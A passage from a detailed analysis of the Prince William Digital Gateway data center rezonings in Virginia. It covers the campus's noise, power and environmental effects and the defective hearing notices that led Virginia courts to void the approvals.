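A slide that the developers showed the Board put woodland at about 15 decibels and conversation at about 60. Every 10 decibels multiplies sound power by 10 and roughly doubles perceived loudness. The night limit was 40 decibels above the woodland figure, so it allowed 10,000 times the sound power and roughly 16 times the loudness. The daytime limit was 45 decibels above it, which allowed about 32,000 times the power and 23 times the loudness. Raphael relied on the same slide when rejecting the argument that the limits should have reassured the neighbors, who in the court's view faced "a multifold increase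 in noise levels at their homes".

The increase would probably have been smaller at many of the houses. Several neighbors testified that their land was very quiet, but the trial record contained no measurements of the existing noise. Fifteen decibels is the level of very still woodland, but thousands of vehicles a day used Pageland Lane. If the night level outside a house was 35 decibels, the limit allowed 100 times the sound power and about four times the loudness. The buildings might also have been quieter than the limits allowed. Still, a fourfold increase in loudness that lasted all night would have been a serious change for people who had moved there for the quiet.

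The noise rules exempted some of the loudest sources, construction and emergency generators. Outdoor construction could run from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on Saturdays.

The limits applied only at the edge of residential land, so they may not have protected nearby homes on land zoned for agriculture. The staff report on Compass lists the Catharpin Valley community among those homes.

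A decibel limit may also fail to prevent the noise that bothers people about data centers, because a steady hum can be more disturbing than passing traffic of the same average level. In the public comments on Prince William County's *Rezoning* page for QTS's southern tract, one opponent objected to "the 24-7 pulsing hum".

Compass offered a way to check its compliance. It promised a sound study before each building permit, any recommended noise controls before the building opened, and another study one month later. The staff counted this as a strength of the application, but they wanted clearer criteria and an assessment of all the generators together instead of one at a time. At the December hearing, the staff acknowledged that they had no in-house expert to review the noise proffers. Nobody had studied the noise that the closest neighborhoods would hear, and Supervisor Robert Weir, who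 opposed the rezonings, apologized to residents for that.

### What the neighbors told the court

At the trial in June 2025, the Oak Valley plaintiffs described the harm they expected from the campus, to help show that they had the right to sue. Cameron Rohrer lived 130 feet from the Compass tract with six children, whom his wife homeschooled. Gabrielle Pyle feared that the noise would distress her autistic son and force the family to move. Jose Medina worried about two polo horses, and Jeffrey Jensen about 25 beehives. Michael Donegan, who had installed and run data centers during 23 years in the Army, called their backup generators "extremely noisy". Stephanie Chartrand, who lived 986 feet from QTS's southern tract, expected to see the buildings in winter.

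Most of them also expected their homes to lose value. According to an earlier complaint, two potential buyers chose another community because Oak Valley was so close to the proposed campus. Two buyers are too few to estimate a loss from, but the fear was plausible, and the court accepted it as such.

The testimony is good evidence of how people used their land and what they stood to lose, but weaker evidence of how loud or visible the campus would have been. Apart from Donegan, the witnesses had little technical experience of data centers, and they had no final layout to respond to.

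### How much electricity the campus would have used

Estimates of the finished campus's demand range from 1.7 to 6 gigawatts. Even the lowest is more than any single nuclear reactor in the United States produces. In Piedmont Environmental Council's *PEC statement on Prince William Digital Gateway latest legal win* (2026), the group's director of land use, Julie Bolthouse, put the demand at potentially more than 3 gigawatts, the bottom of a range of 3 to 6. Dividing the estimates by the approved 22.2 million square feet and the 37 planned buildings makes them easier to compare:

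| Estimated demand | Per square foot | Per building |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 gigawatts | 77 watts | 46 megawatts |
| 3 gigawatts | 135 watts | 81 megawatts |
| 5 gigawatts | 225 watts | 135 megawatts |
| 6 gigawatts | 270 watts | 162 megawatts |

The estimates probably differ mainly because they assume different equipment. A cabinet of ordinary cloud servers may draw around 10 kilowatts, while one full of recent AI chips can draw more than 100. The lowest estimate would fit a campus that mostly housed ordinary servers, and 5 or 6 gigawatts would imply a large share of AI computing. Some estimates may also cover only the computers, while others include cooling. Utilities plan for the most power a customer might need at one time, which is higher than its average use over a year. The tenants and layout were undecided, so nobody could calculate the demand from a finished design.

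The American Battlefield Trust wrote that the campus would use enough energy to power more than 2 million homes. An American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts on average over a year, so 2 million homes would use about 2.4 gigawatts. A campus with a peak demand of 3 gigawatts could plausibly average that much.

Two larger claims by the Piedmont Environmental Council are harder to accept: that the campus could have needed as much energy as all of Northern Virginia's current data centers combined, and that the energy infrastructure for data centers has a footprint 100 times that of the buildings. The council gave no calculation for either.

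The staff also criticized Compass's promises on clean energy. The company had agreed to adopt four measures from a list of 17, but it could leave out buying renewable power, which the staff considered the most effective measure on the list for cutting emissions.

### Substations and power lines

The Trust and the Council both counted 14 substations in the plan, which would lower the voltage of electricity from transmission lines so that buildings could use it. Compass planned six of them, which leaves eight for QTS's two tracts. If the campus had used 3 gigawatts, the substations would have supplied an average of more than 200 megawatts each.

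The existing lines along Pageland Lane could not have carried all of this power, as the county's planners had told the Board. Utilities generally move that much power over 500-kilovolt lines, the highest voltage in Dominion's existing network, and reduce the voltage closer to the customer. The Trust predicted "vast webs of high voltage transmission lines" through historic landscapes. At least some new lines were certain, but the companies had not settled their routes.

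Compass included a map of possible power line routes in its third submission. One route crossed the Manuel Cemetery, where the company's archaeologists had confirmed one marked grave and found another. Compass removed the map from its next submission, so the staff could no longer tell whether the lines would cut through the woods, wildlife corridors and screening trees that the company promised elsewhere in the application.

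The Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, a utility the staff consulted, told them this was a common problem. When nobody plans the routes early, buildings, parking and roads take up the rest of the site, and the utility has to put its lines along the edges, where the buffers are. The staff asked Compass to keep the lines inside the area it would clear for building. Compass promised only "good faith, best efforts" to coordinate with the utilities.

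According to Bolthouse, Dominion tried to move forward with two substations for the campus in late 2025, while the rezonings were still before the courts. Two substations out of 14 do not amount to a commitment to supply several gigawatts by a particular date. Bolthouse also said the Council did not know how much of the campus's demand was in the forecast that Dominion uses to justify new power plants and lines.

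Bolthouse was mainly concerned about who would pay. Local governments approve large campuses without state oversight, Dominion builds the electrical infrastructure the campuses need, and its other customers risk bearing part of the cost. That risk is greatest when a utility builds for a campus that never opens. Dominion's wider need for transmission in the county, which supporters could cite, does not justify the substations and connecting lines that only this campus would have used.

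The American Battlefield Trust's *The Digital Invasion* reports that data centers accounted for 21 percent of Dominion's electricity sales in 2022. It also cites a projection that Virginia's power consumption will rise by 183 percent by 2040 if data centers grow without constraint, and by 15 percent if their growth stops. Stopping one campus reduces that rise in consumption only if its customers do not build elsewhere in Virginia.

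### Water, runoff and woodland

Water use was one of the opponents' weaker arguments. The American Battlefield Trust warned that a single data center can use 3 million to 5 million gallons a day. Existing data centers in the county peaked at 88,000 gallons a day. At that rate, all 37 planned buildings together would have used about 3.3 million gallons a day, roughly what the Trust attributed to one data center. The Digital Gateway's buildings could have needed more because of their size, but the Trust's figure is a poor estimate of water use by data centers in this county.

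Compass put part of the companies' assurances about air cooling and recirculated water into a proffer, promising not to take cooling water from wells or streams or discharge it into streams. That wording still allowed it to use public tap water. Air cooling usually takes more electricity, and it relies on the fans and chillers that the neighbors expected to hear.

The concern about runoff was better founded. Roofs and pavement keep rain from soaking into the ground, and both Rohrer and Jensen depended on wells. The staff found that Compass's stormwater promises exceeded the county's minimum standards, for example by committing it to make 80 percent of its phosphorus reductions on the site. But they objected to its plan to allow stormwater ponds in permanent streams and apparently count them as natural open space.

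In a letter to the Planning Commission, QTS and Compass (2022) praised the plan amendment as a chance to transform the county's economy "in an environmentally responsible way". The amendment aimed to keep 30 percent of the corridor as natural open space, such as existing forest and wetland. A year later, the companies' three applications proposed keeping a combined 17.5 percent. They reached about 31 percent by counting land they would replant, which would need decades to become mature forest. The Virginia Department of Forestry warned of substantial effects on the forest around Conway Robinson, the state forest next to the site, including broken-up habitat and the loss of trees along streams.

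Most of Compass's wildlife corridors were 400 feet wide or less, compared with the county's target of 500 feet and minimum of 300. Its main route led animals across Pageland Lane at two places that the county's route avoided. Compass also proposed to keep some woodland, but its proffers contained so many exceptions to the limits on clearing that the staff could not be sure any particular area would survive.

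## The missing newspaper notice and the December 2023 hearing

The courts voided the rezonings because of how the county advertised the Board's 12 December 2023 hearing, not because of the battlefield, noise or power lines. The county missed its newspaper's deadline, kept the hearing date and tried to compensate with extra notices. It ran two of those notices before the public could read the proposed ordinances. The unavailable text matters more than the missed deadline because it would have been a defect even if every notice had run on time.

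### The unanswered email

The Board planned to run notices in The Washington Post on Tuesday 28 November and Tuesday 5 December. According to Raphael, the Board's clerk emailed the notice and the dates to the newspaper shortly after noon on Monday 20 November. Two hours later the Post replied with a price of $7,509.48 and a warning that "Saved ads will not run unless they are scheduled and submitted." Two minutes later, it asked the clerk to confirm the order by 3 p.m. the next day. She did not reply in time, and no notice appeared on 28 November.

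The county then ran notices on Saturday 2 December, Tuesday 5 December and Saturday 9 December, and kept the hearing on 12 December. This time the clerk received confirmation of each notice, according to emails that opponents obtained through a freedom of information request and described to Bristow Beat (2023).

The county wrote in all three notices that the proposed ordinances "will be available for review" at the clerk's office. Kara Klaas, a witness at the 2025 trial, took the 2 December notice to that office two days after it appeared and asked to see the ordinances. The clerk and deputy clerk told her they would not be available until 7 December. The clerk received them on 7 December, as part of the agenda package for the meeting. The companies' applications were already available online and at the planning office, but the public had five days to read the ordinances the Board would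 vote on.

### The rules in December 2023

State and county timing rules had matched until 1 July 2023, when Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, changed the state's. It dropped the five-day wait between the second notice and the hearing, and instead limited how early the first notice could appear. The county's zoning ordinance, last amended in 2018, still contained the five-day wait. Since nothing prevented the Board from obeying both, the court held that it had to:

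- Publish at least two notices in successive weeks, with at least six days between them (state and county).
- Publish the first notice no more than 14 days before the intended vote (state).
- Hold the hearing at least five days after the second notice, and no more than 21 days after it (county).
- Print the ordinance in full or name a place where people could examine it (state and county). The court read this to mean that the text had to be there when the notice appeared.

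Under these rules, with notices a week apart, the hearing had to fall 12 to 14 days after the first notice. The Board originally planned to hold it on the 14th day.

### Testing the dates

The table shows the number of days from one date to the next for each pair of notices and a hearing on 12 December. It includes the pair the Board originally planned.

| Notices | At least six days between them? | First no more than 14 days before the hearing? | Hearing at least five days after the later notice? | Text available on both dates? |
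|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November and 5 December (planned) | Yes, 7 days apart | Yes, 14 days | Yes, 7 days | No |
| 2 and 5 December | No, 3 days apart | Yes, 10 days | Yes, 7 days | No |
| 2 and 9 December | Yes, 7 days apart | Yes, 10 days | No, 3 days | No |
| 5 and 9 December | No, 4 days apart | Yes, 7 days | No, 3 days | No |

No pair of the newspaper notices met every requirement. The notices of 2 and 9 December came closest, as their timing broke only the county's own five-day rule. The Board and the companies relied on that pair in court and treated the 5 December notice as an extra.

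The Board had known for months that this rule was out of date. On 27 June 2023 it voted 7–0 to start updating its ordinance to match the new state law (*Initiate Amendment(s) to the Zoning Ordinance to Address SB 1151, HB 1450*, 2023), but it did not finish until November 2024. If it had finished before the hearing, the notices of 2 and 9 December would probably have met the timing rules. The county could also have satisfied the old rule by keeping those publication dates and advertising the hearing for 14 December, two days later than planned.

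Neither change would have put the ordinances in the clerk's office by 2 December, nor would confirming the original order with the Post, because the text did not arrive until 7 December. QTS was still revising its proffers on 28 November. *PWDG falls short of the CPA and Zoning Ordinance* (Butler, Bolthouse and Studholme, 2023), a letter to the Board from three environmental groups, gives 29 November as the date on the new versions for QTS's two tracts. The county could have made an earlier draft available, because Virginia law allows a board to amend a proposal after advertising it. But the clerk's testimony suggests that the county normally waited to release the ordinances with the agenda package.

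Virginia has since relaxed the timing rules. According to *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Williams Mullen, the General Assembly abolished the six-day gap in 2025 and now requires only that the second notice appear at least five days before the hearing. The notices of 2 and 5 December would probably meet that requirement, but the ordinances would still have been missing when the notices ran.

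### Whether the county could have started again

Before the hearing, Bristow Beat reported that if it were postponed, it would have to be held in January 2024, on the 19th at the earliest. The new Board would have taken office by then. The newspaper notice rules did not require so long a delay. The court did not work out an alternative date, so the dates below are calculated from the rules.

If the county had published new notices on Thursday 7 December and Thursday 14 December, the five-day wait would have allowed a hearing from 19 December, and the 14-day limit would have allowed a vote until 21 December. The same Board, with Wheeler still in the chair, could have held the hearing on any of those three days, seven to nine days later than planned.

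The Post could probably have printed the notices in time. In November it had asked for confirmation a week before publication, but that was Thanksgiving week. The first replacement notice appeared four days after the one that failed to run. For a notice on 7 December, the county would have had to place its order between 30 November and 3 December, around the time it was arranging the replacement notices. It is less certain that the text would have been available in time, because the clerk received it on 7 December. Starting the notices on 8 December would have removed that doubt and moved the hearing to between 20 and 22 December.

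Letters to neighbors would not have been an obstacle. According to *16.11 Procedural Issues*, a chapter in a legal reference work, Virginia requires them at least five days before a hearing, and a locality must mail them again if it continues the hearing to another date. The Land Lawyers' *Prince William County Zoning Text Amendment* (2018) gives the county's normal notification radius as 500 feet, or 1,320 feet when a proposal exceeds the usual height limit. For a hearing on 19 December, the letters had to go out by the 14th. Compass had already given the county a list of owners within 500 feet of its tract.

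The roadside signs would have been harder. Prince William County tells applicants in *Sign Posting for Public Hearings* (2025) to put up signs at least 15 days before a hearing, and to post the property again if the county defers the hearing because of improper notice. If the same rule applied in 2023, signs for a hearing between 19 and 21 December were due by 4 to 6 December, and signs for the shorter postponement to 14 December were due on 29 November, the day after the missed notice. A property with a long frontage needs a sign every 200 feet, so posting tracts of several hundred acres was real work. But the companies were responsible for the signs, and they wanted a vote that year.

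QTS had asked Wheeler to schedule the hearing before the end of 2023, and Bristow Beat linked the request to a one-year limit on the Board's time to act. The companies' lawyer cited the same limit in the appeals court to argue that the county could not have postponed the hearing. Raphael rejected the argument, partly because the year starts again whenever an applicant changes its application. All three applications had changed after the Planning Commission's hearing in November.

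The county could probably have held a properly advertised hearing before Christmas, but only if it had decided within about a week of the missed notice to postpone the 12 December hearing. Instead, it kept the date and added notices. By the time opponents formally objected, it was too late to advertise and hold a new hearing before Christmas.

### The warnings

On 11 December, the day before the hearing, the lawyer and state senator Chap Petersen wrote to Wheeler on behalf of the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, a local group that opposed the campus. Petersen argued that the notice of 5 December had come too soon after the first and the notice of 9 December too close to the hearing. He asked the Board to postpone the hearing and threatened to sue if it did not.

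Butler and colleagues wrote to the Board the same day and also objected to the three-day gap between the first two notices. They pointed out that the companies had still not requested a waiver for leaving building locations off their plans, and that county law required developers to promise "strict accordance" with their proffers. QTS had offered "substantial conformance" and Compass only "accordance".

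In a letter to the county attorney, Compass's lawyers instead blamed the Post for the missed notice, according to DCist, a Washington local news site. The company was also still changing its offer, and on 11 December it sent the county another set of proffers in response to the 7 December staff report (Compass Datacenters, 2023).

### The 27-hour meeting

The Board heard all three rezonings together. Prince William County's *Logistical Information for the Board of County Supervisors Meeting* (2023) gave each speaker three minutes per rezoning, or nine in total. WUSA9, a Washington television station, reported that people began lining up at 4:30 a.m. for a 10 a.m. start and that more than 300 signed up to speak. Public comment took a little over 17 hours, though 300 people using their full nine minutes would have taken 45.

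The turnout shows that many people knew about the hearing despite the late notice, although Irving later found that three of the neighbors who sued had not. Those who knew had only five days to study the staff's updated reports, which came out with the ordinances on 7 December and were thousands of pages long, according to InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors approve PW Digital Gateway* (2023). Republican supervisors complained that they had not had enough time to read them.

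The Board began the meeting in closed session, where it consulted its lawyers about "probable litigation". When the supervisors returned, Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice. The motion failed five to three, with the Democrats against and the Republicans in favor. The Board had earlier split along the same lines when it rejected Jeanine Lawson's proposal to leave major land-use decisions to the next Board, as described in Potomac Local's *Prince William supervisors kill measure that could have delayed Digital Gateway vote* (2023).

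On the morning of 12 December, the newspaper rules still barely allowed for a hearing before the end of the year. If the Post had again needed four days to print a notice, notices on 16 and 23 December would have allowed a hearing on Thursday 28 or Friday 29 December. Under the sign rule as it stood in 2025, the companies would have had a day or two to put up new signs. If the Post had needed a week, the only date left in the year would have been Sunday 31 December. A vote to postpone would therefore probably have left the decision to the new Board. Jefferson, the incoming chair, opposed the project, and InsideNoVa wrote that a January vote could have killed it. Supervisor Yesli Vega suggested during the meeting that the majority was rushing so that Wheeler could still vote. Vega opposed the project, but the calendar makes her suggestion plausible.

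The companies and the staff gave presentations for about six hours. Chris Perez, the lead planner on two of the applications, said he had seen Dunkin' Donuts shops take longer to get through the process. Planning staff said some county departments, including the county's experts on the local watershed, had not been able to comment on the final drafts. When Lawson and Weir questioned the staff and companies at length, the Board limited each supervisor's time for questions.

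In the early hours of 13 December, while residents were still speaking, both companies submitted new proffers. They added wording to encourage the use of renewable energy and promised archaeological work to find the limits of a cemetery. The companies said they were responding to concerns from supervisors and the public, and both changes addressed weaknesses that opponents or staff had pointed out. Virginia law allows a board to accept such changes during a hearing if they do not materially affect the overall proposal. Weir considered the changes substantive and wanted the Planning Commission to review them. "I've been up for 29.5 hours, and you want me to read legalese," he said. Staff told Lawson they had not been able to vet the new text thoroughly. Many residents had therefore commented on an earlier version of the proffers.

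Weir then moved to deny all three rezonings. Boddye, a Democrat, joined the three Republicans, and the motion failed on a 4–4 tie. Boddye was worried about the southern end of the site, closest to the battlefield and the state forest, and asked QTS to build less there. After QTS agreed, Angry moved to approve all three. Wheeler, Angry, Margaret Franklin and Andrea Bailey voted in favor, Weir, Lawson and Vega voted against, and Boddye abstained. If Boddye had voted against the motion, it would have failed on another tie, so QTS's late concession on its smaller tract probably secured approval for the whole campus, including Compass's part.

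The meeting ended at 1:14 p.m. on 13 December. State law gave opponents 30 days to challenge the rezonings over the defective notices, and both groups of landowners sued within that time.

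## Whether the defects should have voided the approvals

The Board and the companies argued that the public knew about the hearing. People had commented for more than 17 hours, and three of the Oak Valley plaintiffs were among the speakers. The county had run three newspaper notices when the law required two, and anyone could read the companies' applications online. Notice rules exist to let people find out about a hearing and take part. If people who took part can undo the vote because a clerk missed an email, the rules mainly give the losing side a second chance. Bisnow's *Blackstone's QTS Files Appeal To Save Massive Virginia Data Center Campus* quotes QTS as saying that the plaintiffs had been "fully aware" of the rezonings and that the appeals court had relied on "highly technical notice provisions that harmed no one".

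The landowners replied that the Board had no power to hold the vote. A Virginia county can rezone land only with the state legislature's permission and by the steps the legislature prescribes. One of those steps is to publish two notices that tell readers where to find the text of the proposed ordinance. A large turnout at the hearing can't make up for skipping this step, because the county owes notice to all its residents, including those who never heard of the hearing and those who heard of it but could not find out what the ordinances contained.

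The Court of Appeals agreed with the landowners about the source of the Board's power, so the Board and the companies had to show either that the notices were lawful or that these plaintiffs had no right to complain.

### Why defective notice voids an ordinance

Virginia's Supreme Court tied a locality's zoning power to public notice decades before the Digital Gateway. In a 1983 case about the town of Vinton, which Raphael relied on, the court described the steps for making zoning law. The governing body proposes a change, the planning commission advertises and holds a hearing, and the governing body then advertises and holds its own. By completing these steps, the governing body "acquires the same authority" over zoning that it has over other legislation. Ten years later, the court declared an Alexandria ordinance void ab initio because the city's planning commission had not advertised for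 two successive weeks.

In 2002 Spotsylvania County's supervisors advertised proposed growth controls as a plan to "amend development standards" in certain zoning districts. That phrase covered density, road frontage, lot sizes and building heights, so owners could not tell from the notice what might change on their land. *Glazebrook v. Board of Supervisors of Spotsylvania County* (Lemons, 2003) held that the supervisors had acted outside their powers and that the ordinances were void ab initio. Lemons wrote that the notice law is meant "to generate informed public participation" and that the legislature did not expect citizens to do legal research before deciding whether to attend the hearing.

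The word "informed" weakens the argument from the 17 hours of comment. A large turnout shows that people knew about the hearing, but not that they had a fair chance to study what the Board was about to adopt.

The Supreme Court applied the same remedy to a much larger ordinance in 2023, in *Berry v. Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County*. Fairfax had replaced its entire zoning code in March 2021 at meetings held electronically because of the pandemic. The court held that the law did not allow the county to adopt the code that way and declared it void ab initio. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor, this meant the new code had never had legal force, so the 1978 code governed recent and pending decisions. Fairfax then readopted the new code at an in-person meeting, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. A county can therefore correct this kind of mistake by voting again, but the new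 vote does not make the original one valid.

Treating the approvals as void ab initio meant QTS and Compass had never gained the right to build data centers on Pageland Lane, even during the 20 months between the Board's vote and Irving's ruling. It also meant the landowners did not have to prove that a properly advertised hearing would have ended differently.

### The newspaper or the clerk

The defense that came closest to succeeding was that The Washington Post was to blame for the missing first notice. This defense relied on a provision that the General Assembly had created only in 2022. The provision treats a locality as having met the notice requirements if it sent a "correct and timely notice request", the newspaper failed to publish the notice, and the notice then ran in the next available edition.

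In the Burke case, Judge Hudson accepted this defense without hearing witnesses. The Board and the companies had filed a demurrer, which asks a judge to dismiss a claim because it would fail even if the plaintiff's facts were true. Hudson agreed with the landowners that the notices broke the spacing rules, but he concluded from more than 66,000 pages of county records that the county had made a proper request and the Post had failed to carry it out.

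Judge Irving did not think the records in the Oak Valley case could settle who was at fault, so she held a trial. Three Post employees testified in depositions that they would not publish an advertisement until the customer confirmed the proof. The clerk had asked the newspaper for a sworn statement accepting responsibility, but the newspaper refused. The landowners also produced other emails in which the Post had told the clerk clearly whether it had accepted an advertisement. Irving found the county at fault.

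Hudson's ruling only weakly supports the Board's version of events. At that stage a judge must read the facts in the plaintiffs' favor, and the Burke plaintiffs had alleged that the county inquired about an advertisement but never bought it. Raphael held that the documents supported their allegation and that Hudson should have let the claim proceed. Irving's finding rested on testimony, and an appeals court overturns such a finding only if it is plainly wrong or no evidence supports it.

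County staff seem to have believed their own account. Broadband Breakfast's *Yearslong Data Center Dispute Heads to Virginia Supreme Court* (2026) quotes an internal email of 30 November 2023 that said "County staff did everything properly" but conceded there would "likely be a legal argument".

The Board and the companies also argued that blame was irrelevant because "fails to publish" means only that the newspaper did not print the notice, for whatever reason. Those three words alone could mean that, but the reading is harder to defend alongside the requirement of a correct and timely request, because the Post had told the clerk that her request was incomplete. The bill's supporters had also said that localities should not suffer when "a newspaper is negligent". The court concluded that the provision covers only a newspaper's fault or mistake.

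If the Board had won this point, the notice of 2 December would have replaced the one planned for 28 November, and its closeness to the notice of 5 December might no longer have mattered. But the Board would still have had to show that a daily newspaper's "next available edition" came four days after the missed date. It would also have had to explain how a provision about newspapers' mistakes could excuse the county's failure to have the ordinances ready.

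### A place to read a text that was not there

The Board's defense of the missing text relied on the wording of the requirement that a notice name the place where people may examine the ordinance. The Board argued that a notice could meet this requirement by naming the clerk's office and saying that the documents would be available there later. Virginia's open-government law requires a public body to release meeting materials when its members receive them, and the county had done that on 7 December.

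Raphael rejected this reading for several reasons. A county that chooses to print an ordinance in full must have the text, and the option of referring readers to a copy exists only to save the expense of printing a long document. The open-government law ensures that the public sees the agenda package as soon as the supervisors do, but it does not replace the separate advertising rules. If it did, a chair could withhold an ordinance until the day before the hearing, which the court said "would invite sandbagging".

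A change in the law made the text more important than it had been in *Glazebrook*. Until July 2023, every notice had to contain a descriptive summary of the proposal. The General Assembly then dropped the summary but kept the requirement to identify where the proposal could be reviewed, so the copy at the clerk's office became readers' main way to learn the details. At the same time, it barred a county from zoning land for a more intensive use than the documents "made available for examination" had shown, unless it held another hearing. That safeguard makes little sense without documents to compare with the final ordinance.

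The companies' published applications were a partial substitute for the ordinance, but the court held that they did not count, because the notices sent readers to the clerk and the law refers to the ordinance itself. The difference mattered in practice because QTS was still changing its proffers after the date set for the first notice, so someone who had studied an earlier application could not be sure what the Board would vote on.

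At oral argument in the Court of Appeals, a lawyer for the developers claimed that the ordinances had been at the clerk's office on 2 December. The court found nothing to support this in the pages the lawyer cited, and the clerk's testimony contradicted it.

The requirement entitles the public to read a real draft, but not necessarily the final one, because a county may still amend an ordinance and accept revised proffers after advertising.

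### Counting the third notice as the second

The Board and the companies had a better argument about the spacing of the notices. State law required notice "at least twice", so they treated the 5 December notice as an extra and counted the six days between the notices of 2 and 9 December. If a county advertised every day for two weeks, its second notice would appear one day after its first, but nobody would say it had given the public too little warning.

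Groups representing commercial developers and home builders filed a brief supporting this argument, calling it "absurd" to punish a county for publishing more notices than the law requires. Raphael wrote that the argument had "logical force" but did not rule on it, because the 9 December notice failed for other reasons. The text had been missing when the earlier notices ran, and one good notice could not satisfy a rule that required two. The 9 December notice also broke the county's own five-day rule.

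The companies responded that the new state law had displaced the county's five-day rule. The General Assembly had removed the rule from state law in 2023 as part of an effort to standardize notice requirements. The argument had some appeal, since keeping old local rules defeats the purpose of a standard. But Virginia courts set aside a local ordinance only when it and the state law "cannot coexist". The county's original schedule would have satisfied both, which was strong evidence that the two could coexist.

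The court could also rely on an earlier Arlington case, in which the Supreme Court of Virginia voided a rezoning because the county ignored its own ordinance. A county may therefore set stricter notice rules than the state does, but it must follow them until it repeals them.

### Actual notice and the people who spoke

Under a Virginia provision dating from 1993, anyone who had actual notice of a proceeding, or actively took part in it, can't challenge it for lack of "the written notice required by this section". The Board and the companies argued that this barred claims by anyone who had known about the December 2023 hearing.

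Irving accepted their interpretation of the law, so the landowners won at trial only because she found that three of them, Ian Mirkes, Jose Medina and Michael Donegan, had not known about the hearing. The Court of Appeals upheld her judgment but rejected that interpretation. It held that "written notice" means the letters a county sends to the owners of affected and neighboring land, which the legislature had repeatedly treated as a separate duty from newspaper advertising. A neighbor who attends a hearing has not been harmed by a missing letter, but can't waive the right of everyone else in the county to public notice.

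The companies relied on two earlier decisions. In one, Norfolk's city council had refused two businesses permission to serve alcohol, and the businesses complained that it had not given them adequate notice of a meeting where their representatives spoke. In the other, a Surry County supervisor named Drewry challenged a permit for a methane-gas facility after attending all three hearings on it. Raphael read both as cases about notice to individuals. The newspaper notices in Drewry's case had met the timing rules, so that court had no reason to decide whether attendance could excuse defective notices.

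If knowing about a hearing excused a badly timed notice, as the companies argued, it might also excuse a county's failure to publish any notice. The people most likely to sue over a rezoning are those who followed it closely, so under the companies' interpretation there would seldom be anyone who could enforce the advertising rules.

QTS had the most to gain from this defense. Stephanie Chartrand was the only Oak Valley plaintiff with the right to challenge the rezoning of QTS's southern tract, and she had spoken at the hearing. If attendance had barred her claim, the Oak Valley suit could not have voided that rezoning. The Burke plaintiffs might still have defeated the rezoning, but their case would have had to go back to the trial court. The appeals court also could not simply rely on Irving's finding that three plaintiffs had been unaware of the hearing, because none of them lived near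 the southern tract.

### A qualified neighbor for each rezoning

To have standing to challenge the rezoning of someone else's land in Virginia, a person must own or occupy property close to that land and face a particular harm that the general public does not share. The harm need not have happened yet.

Irving had treated the three rezonings as one. She measured the distance from each plaintiff's home to the edge of the whole Digital Gateway, reasoning that the Board and the companies had acted "in tandem". The companies did promote a single campus, and the Board advertised and heard the applications together. But the appeals court held that the three ordinances were legally independent. A person who lives beside one tract may be miles from another and unharmed by its development. Raphael cited the principle that "standing is not dispensed in gross", which the US Supreme Court had applied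 when it ruled that taxpayers could not use their right to challenge a local tax benefit to challenge a state one.

The Board and the companies had asked for this ruling, but it didn't help them, because the court then found at least one qualified neighbor for each tract:

| Rezoning | Plaintiffs with standing | Distance from the tract |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | Cameron Rohrer | 130 feet |
| | Jeffrey Jensen, Jose Medina, John Bradshaw and the Oak Valley Homeowners Association | Within 500 feet |
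| | Gabrielle Pyle | 1,650 feet |
| | Michael Donegan | 1,820 feet |
| Digital Gateway North (QTS) | Jose Medina | About 1,300 feet |
| Digital Gateway South (QTS) | Stephanie Chartrand | 986 feet |

Some of the evidence came from the defendants. Compass had certified a list of owners within 500 feet of its tract, and the defense introduced that list at trial. Medina did not know which rezonings were near his property, but the defendants put him roughly 1,300 feet from QTS's northern tract in their appeal brief, and the court held them to that statement. They also said that a dense line of trees stood in between, but the court refused to consider this because they had not mentioned it at trial.

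The challenge to each of QTS's rezonings therefore depended on one person's standing, which is all the law requires. The harm can also be minor. In an earlier case about a gas pipeline, the same court found that a woman had standing because she would lose the use of her driveway during working hours for up to a week. The permanent noise and lower property values that the neighbors described fearing at trial were clearly greater harms.

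The companies also argued that a resident who knew about the hearing should be able to sue only if the advertising failure had hurt that resident in particular. The Supreme Court had already rejected a similar argument in another zoning case. When a county breaks a procedural rule that protects everyone, people harmed by the resulting decision may enforce the rule.

Treating each rezoning separately could still matter in other cases, because a developer that divides a large project into several applications may end up with an interior tract that has no close neighbors outside the project. The law firm Williams Mullen nevertheless advises developers to assume that opponents of a big industrial rezoning will find someone with standing, even when the approvals are separate.

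### How far the word "technicality" fits

Under the court's reasoning, the rezonings would have been void even if the ordinances had been ready in time, because the 9 December notice would still have appeared two days too late under a county rule that the state had already dropped from its own law. "Technicality" is a fair word for that defect, because two more days between a newspaper notice and a hearing would probably not have changed what most residents knew about a project they had been arguing over for more than two years.

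The missing text is a different problem because it affected people who already knew about the hearing and wanted to prepare, and more notices could not make up for it. Tom's Hardware's phrase "newspaper-notice technicality" therefore describes only part of the case.

Virginia law gives the two defects the same consequence. The court acknowledged that missing a deadline "by even one day" makes an ordinance invalid and may waste months of work by staff and the applicant. The industry groups had objected to this strictness when they complained about punishing a county for its extra notices. They had also wrongly accused Irving of penalizing the county for not having staff reports and other supplementary papers ready. She had applied the requirement only to the ordinances themselves.

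Raphael replied that the choice belonged to the legislature. The General Assembly could have required only reasonable notice or substantial compliance, as it did for localities that want to abandon a road, which need only "substantially" follow the notice procedure. For zoning it wrote exact rules, knowing that the courts voided approvals that violated such rules. A court that relaxed those rules would undo the legislature's choice and encourage other localities to be careless.

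This answer is persuasive about what the law was, but it doesn't show that the law was wise. Under a substantial-compliance test, the Board would probably have won on the spacing of the notices. It could have lost on the text, because five days was a short time to study three long ordinances, but a judge could also have given weight to the online applications and the long hearing. The result would have been less predictable than under a strict rule, which is at least easy to follow. A county that notices its mistake before the vote can postpone the hearing.

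The 30-day deadline for suing over defective notice also limits the risk to developers, who no longer face such a claim once the deadline passes. It did not protect QTS and Compass because their opponents sued in time, and the companies then spent more than two years in court.

### The earlier suit over the comprehensive plan amendment

Most of the Oak Valley plaintiffs had already lost a case over a different part of the law on public hearings. They sued in 2022 to invalidate the comprehensive plan amendment, arguing that the Board had a duty to listen to and consider what people said at the hearing before it voted.

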